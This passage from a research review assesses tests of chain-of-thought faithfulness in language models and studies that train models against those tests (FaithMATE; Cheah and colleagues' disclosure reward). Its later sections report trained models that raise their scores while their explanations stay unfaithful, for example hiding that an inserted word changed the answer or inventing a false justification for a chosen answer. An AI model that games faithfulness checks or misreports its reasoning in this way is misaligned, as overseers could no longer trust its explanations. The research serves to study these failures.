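$F$ is the test, and $Z$ is a set of pairs in which explanation $u$ fits the planted fact and $v$ doesn't. The value of $d$ is 1 if the test scores $u$ higher, 0.5 if they tie and 0 if it scores $v$ higher. Guessing would give 0.5.

In the main experiments, the researchers planted a fact by stating it in the prompt, and they supplied both explanations. To check that the planting worked, they measured whether the model predicted the matching explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking questions like the one about Rihanna, but less than half the time for a set of analogies, so they called the analogy results unreliable. The table gives the ratings for the other three tasks, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

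| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens (replace the explanation with dots) | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering (cut it short) | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, for a chain-of-thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
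| CC-SHAP, for an explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler Tokens beat every other chain-of-thought test on all three tasks, with both models. Most of the other tests were close to guessing.

The result for simulatability is weak evidence about simulatability in general. In this version, a small language model predicts the answer to the original question, and both explanations point to "no", so its predictions barely distinguish them. Mayne and colleagues' version, which uses altered questions, might do better. For example, someone who reads that the model takes Rihanna for a lawyer should predict that it will answer "yes" to "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" The method of rating tests also doesn't work for tests that insert words into the question, because those require the model to write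 a new explanation.

### What the best test detects

The Filler Tokens test compares the probability of the answer when the model has the explanation with its probability when the model has only dots. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with one short string. When two explanations are compared this way, the replacement is the same for both, so the explanation that makes the answer more probable scores higher. This variant did better than the original on every task except counting, where it did about the same.

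That works for the Rihanna example because the wrong explanation contradicts a fact in the prompt. It might not work for the hypothetical model that answers "fridge" because of the word "Tuesday". An explanation about cold and bacteria could raise the probability of "fridge" more than the true explanation does, and would then get the higher score. So Filler Tokens has passed a test of detecting explanations that contradict the prompt, which is easier than distinguishing the model's real reason from a better-sounding one.

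The ranking also depends on how the scores are calculated. The published version counts only a fall in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness, since it would be odd to credit an explanation because the model became more confident without it. An appendix to Zaman and Srivastava's preprint gives scores based on the size of the change in either direction. On the counting task with the 7B model, Paraphrasing scores 0.741 and Filler Tokens 0.330 in the appendix, compared with 0.425 and 0.630 in the published version.

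Lanham and colleagues' original versions of the four editing tests record only whether the answer changed. With Qwen2.5-7B, they scored between 0.444 and 0.571 on every task, so they distinguished the two explanations about as well as guessing would.

### Training on one test and measuring with the others

If two tests measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system called FaithMATE. Sun's thesis, which includes the paper, describes FaithMATE as a way to examine how reliable the tests are, but the paper itself claims only to measure how far the tests agree, without verifying that any of them is valid.

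FaithMATE samples 40 chains of thought for each question and scores them with one test. It then trains the model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the highest-scoring chain, while direct preference optimization makes that chain more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.

The models were Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and the questions came from OpenBookQA and LogiQA, a set of logic problems. Combining three models, two question sets and two training methods gives 12 trained models for each test used for training. The table shows how many of the 12 improved on each test. "Unlearning" is the method of Tutek and colleagues, which removes steps from the model's parameters. Its score here is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on.

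| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistakes | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding Mistakes | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Filler Tokens | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

If training on one test had only random effects on the others, about 6 of the 12 models would improve on each. In most cases more than 6 improved, so the tests have something in common. The main exception is that after training on Adding Mistakes, 8 of the 12 models did worse on Paraphrasing, including all 6 trained on OpenBookQA.

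Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. This conclusion depends partly on their leaving out one of the 12 models trained on unlearning because it did exceptionally badly on the other tests. They keep the corresponding models for the other targets. With the omitted model included, as in the table above, training on unlearning improved the other scores in 48 of 60 cases (80%), while training on the four editing tests improved unlearning in 40 of 48 (83%). Unlearning still has a small advantage on the editing tests alone, where training on it improved scores in 75% of cases, compared with 67% for training on a different editing test.

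The gains were small. On OpenBookQA, training directly on unlearning raised the share of influential steps by about 5 percentage points on average, from starting values that ranged between 14% and 22%.

Training raised every model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, by an average of 7.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 with preference optimization, and hardly changed accuracy on LogiQA. Some of the OpenBookQA gains look too large to accept without checking. One version of Qwen2.5-7B went from 79.2% to 99.0%, but elsewhere the paper gives an accuracy before training of about 89% on a sample of these questions.

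### Rewarding a model for disclosing an influence

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they earn. They inserted something into a question and gave this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$I$ is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would get only half the possible reward.

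Some insertions were random words and others were hints towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives the correlation between $I$ and $M$ before and after training, for models tested on the kind of insertion they were trained on.

| Model and insertion | New questions from the training datasets | Two other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
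| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hints | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains were large on familiar kinds of questions. On the other datasets, the models trained on hints kept some or all of the gain, but those trained on random words stayed near zero. The hints may transfer better because they come from a short list of set phrases, so a model can learn to detect a teacher's or a friend's opinion whatever the question is about.

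Training on one kind of insertion did little for the other. The only clear gain on new questions from the training datasets was for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words after training on hints. (The paper's text describes this transfer as going the other way, but its results table gives it in this direction.)

Cheah and colleagues used supervised training to teach models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word or hint had changed their answer. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between these responses and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for hints. But the trained models still left the influence out of their explanations, often writing that the word had not affected their decision.

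The study did not measure how training affected accuracy. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, which could leave out context that a reader needs. The rewards rely on a record of which insertions changed the original model's answers, but training may change those answers. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old record.

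The same reward could train XplainLLM's explanation writer, since it requires only the explained model's answers and the writer's text. But the writer might learn to predict which words usually matter without using the reason-elements.

### Learning to pass the test

The main worry about all such training can be put as a short argument:

1. Training changes a model in whatever way most easily raises its score.
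2. Every test looks for a sign of faithfulness, such as a mention of an influential word, and an unfaithful explanation can show the same sign.
3. A higher score after training is therefore not enough to show that the explanations have become more faithful.

One of Cheah and colleagues' examples illustrates the second step. Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, and the model must choose what Remy will want to do next. Llama-3.1-8B normally chose the option about giving directions in an organized fashion. When the odd word "tutorially" appeared before "organized", it switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model mentioned "tutorially" in its explanation and earned the full reward. But it also wrote that Remy would go on "without worrying about" whether the directions were accurate, which contradicts its chosen answer,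 and it did not say that the word had changed its choice.

FaithMATE gives two similar cases, including one in which Qwen2.5-7B explained that growing plants get more leaves. After training, the model made the same argument with fewer redundant remarks, and its score on Adding Mistakes rose from 0.01 to 0.99. This test swaps a single word for its opposite, so the score may depend heavily on which word is swapped.

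In the other case, the question was which wheel would stop a car quicker. Before training, the model reasoned that dry brake pads work best and then chose the wheel with wet ones. After training, it made the same wrong choice but claimed that wet pads grip better because water acts as "a bonding agent". Its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The reasoning and answer do agree better, as Sun and colleagues say, but the model could have either relied on the false claim about water or made it up to defend an answer it already favoured.

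The broader results are more encouraging than these single examples. Training on the editing tests, which change the text, usually improved the unlearning score, which comes from changing the model's parameters. A trick that works on only one test should not help on the others. Some kinds of training can also make an explanation more faithful by changing the model. If a model learns to depend on its written steps, those steps describe more accurately how it reaches its answers.

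But transfer between similar tests is weaker evidence. Early Answering and Filler Tokens both remove text from the chain and measure the fall in the answer's probability, so a trick that works on one may well work on the other. A model whose answers have become easier to change could also do better on several tests, including unlearning.

The most direct check would be to plant a reason in a model by teaching it the rule about milk and Tuesday, train its explanations to score well on one of these tests, and count how often the explanations mention the day. If the score rose but the explanations still cited cold and bacteria, that would confirm the worry for that test.

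### Why tests need not agree

Tests that disagree can still be useful together. A model scores well on Paraphrasing if it keeps its answer when the chain is reworded, and on Adding Mistakes if it changes its answer when the chain's content changes. A model that reasons from its chain should do both. One that ignores its chain would do well on Paraphrasing and badly on Adding Mistakes, and one that reacts to any change in the text would do the reverse. Either test alone could therefore mislead, but together they can rule out both kinds of model. The fall in Paraphrasing scores after training on Adding Mistakes suggests that some of the models became more sensitive to wording as well as to content.

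*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* similarly warns against relying only on whether a model mentions a hint. It recommends combining that test with others, including tests that damage the chain of thought.

Using several tests helps most when they have different weaknesses and each gives the right result in cases where faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava's results cast doubt on whether Paraphrasing and Adding Mistakes can do the latter, at least for the small models they used, and they did not evaluate unlearning. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreements that make a combination of tests useful, so it is better to report each score separately. Reports should also mark any test that was used in training.
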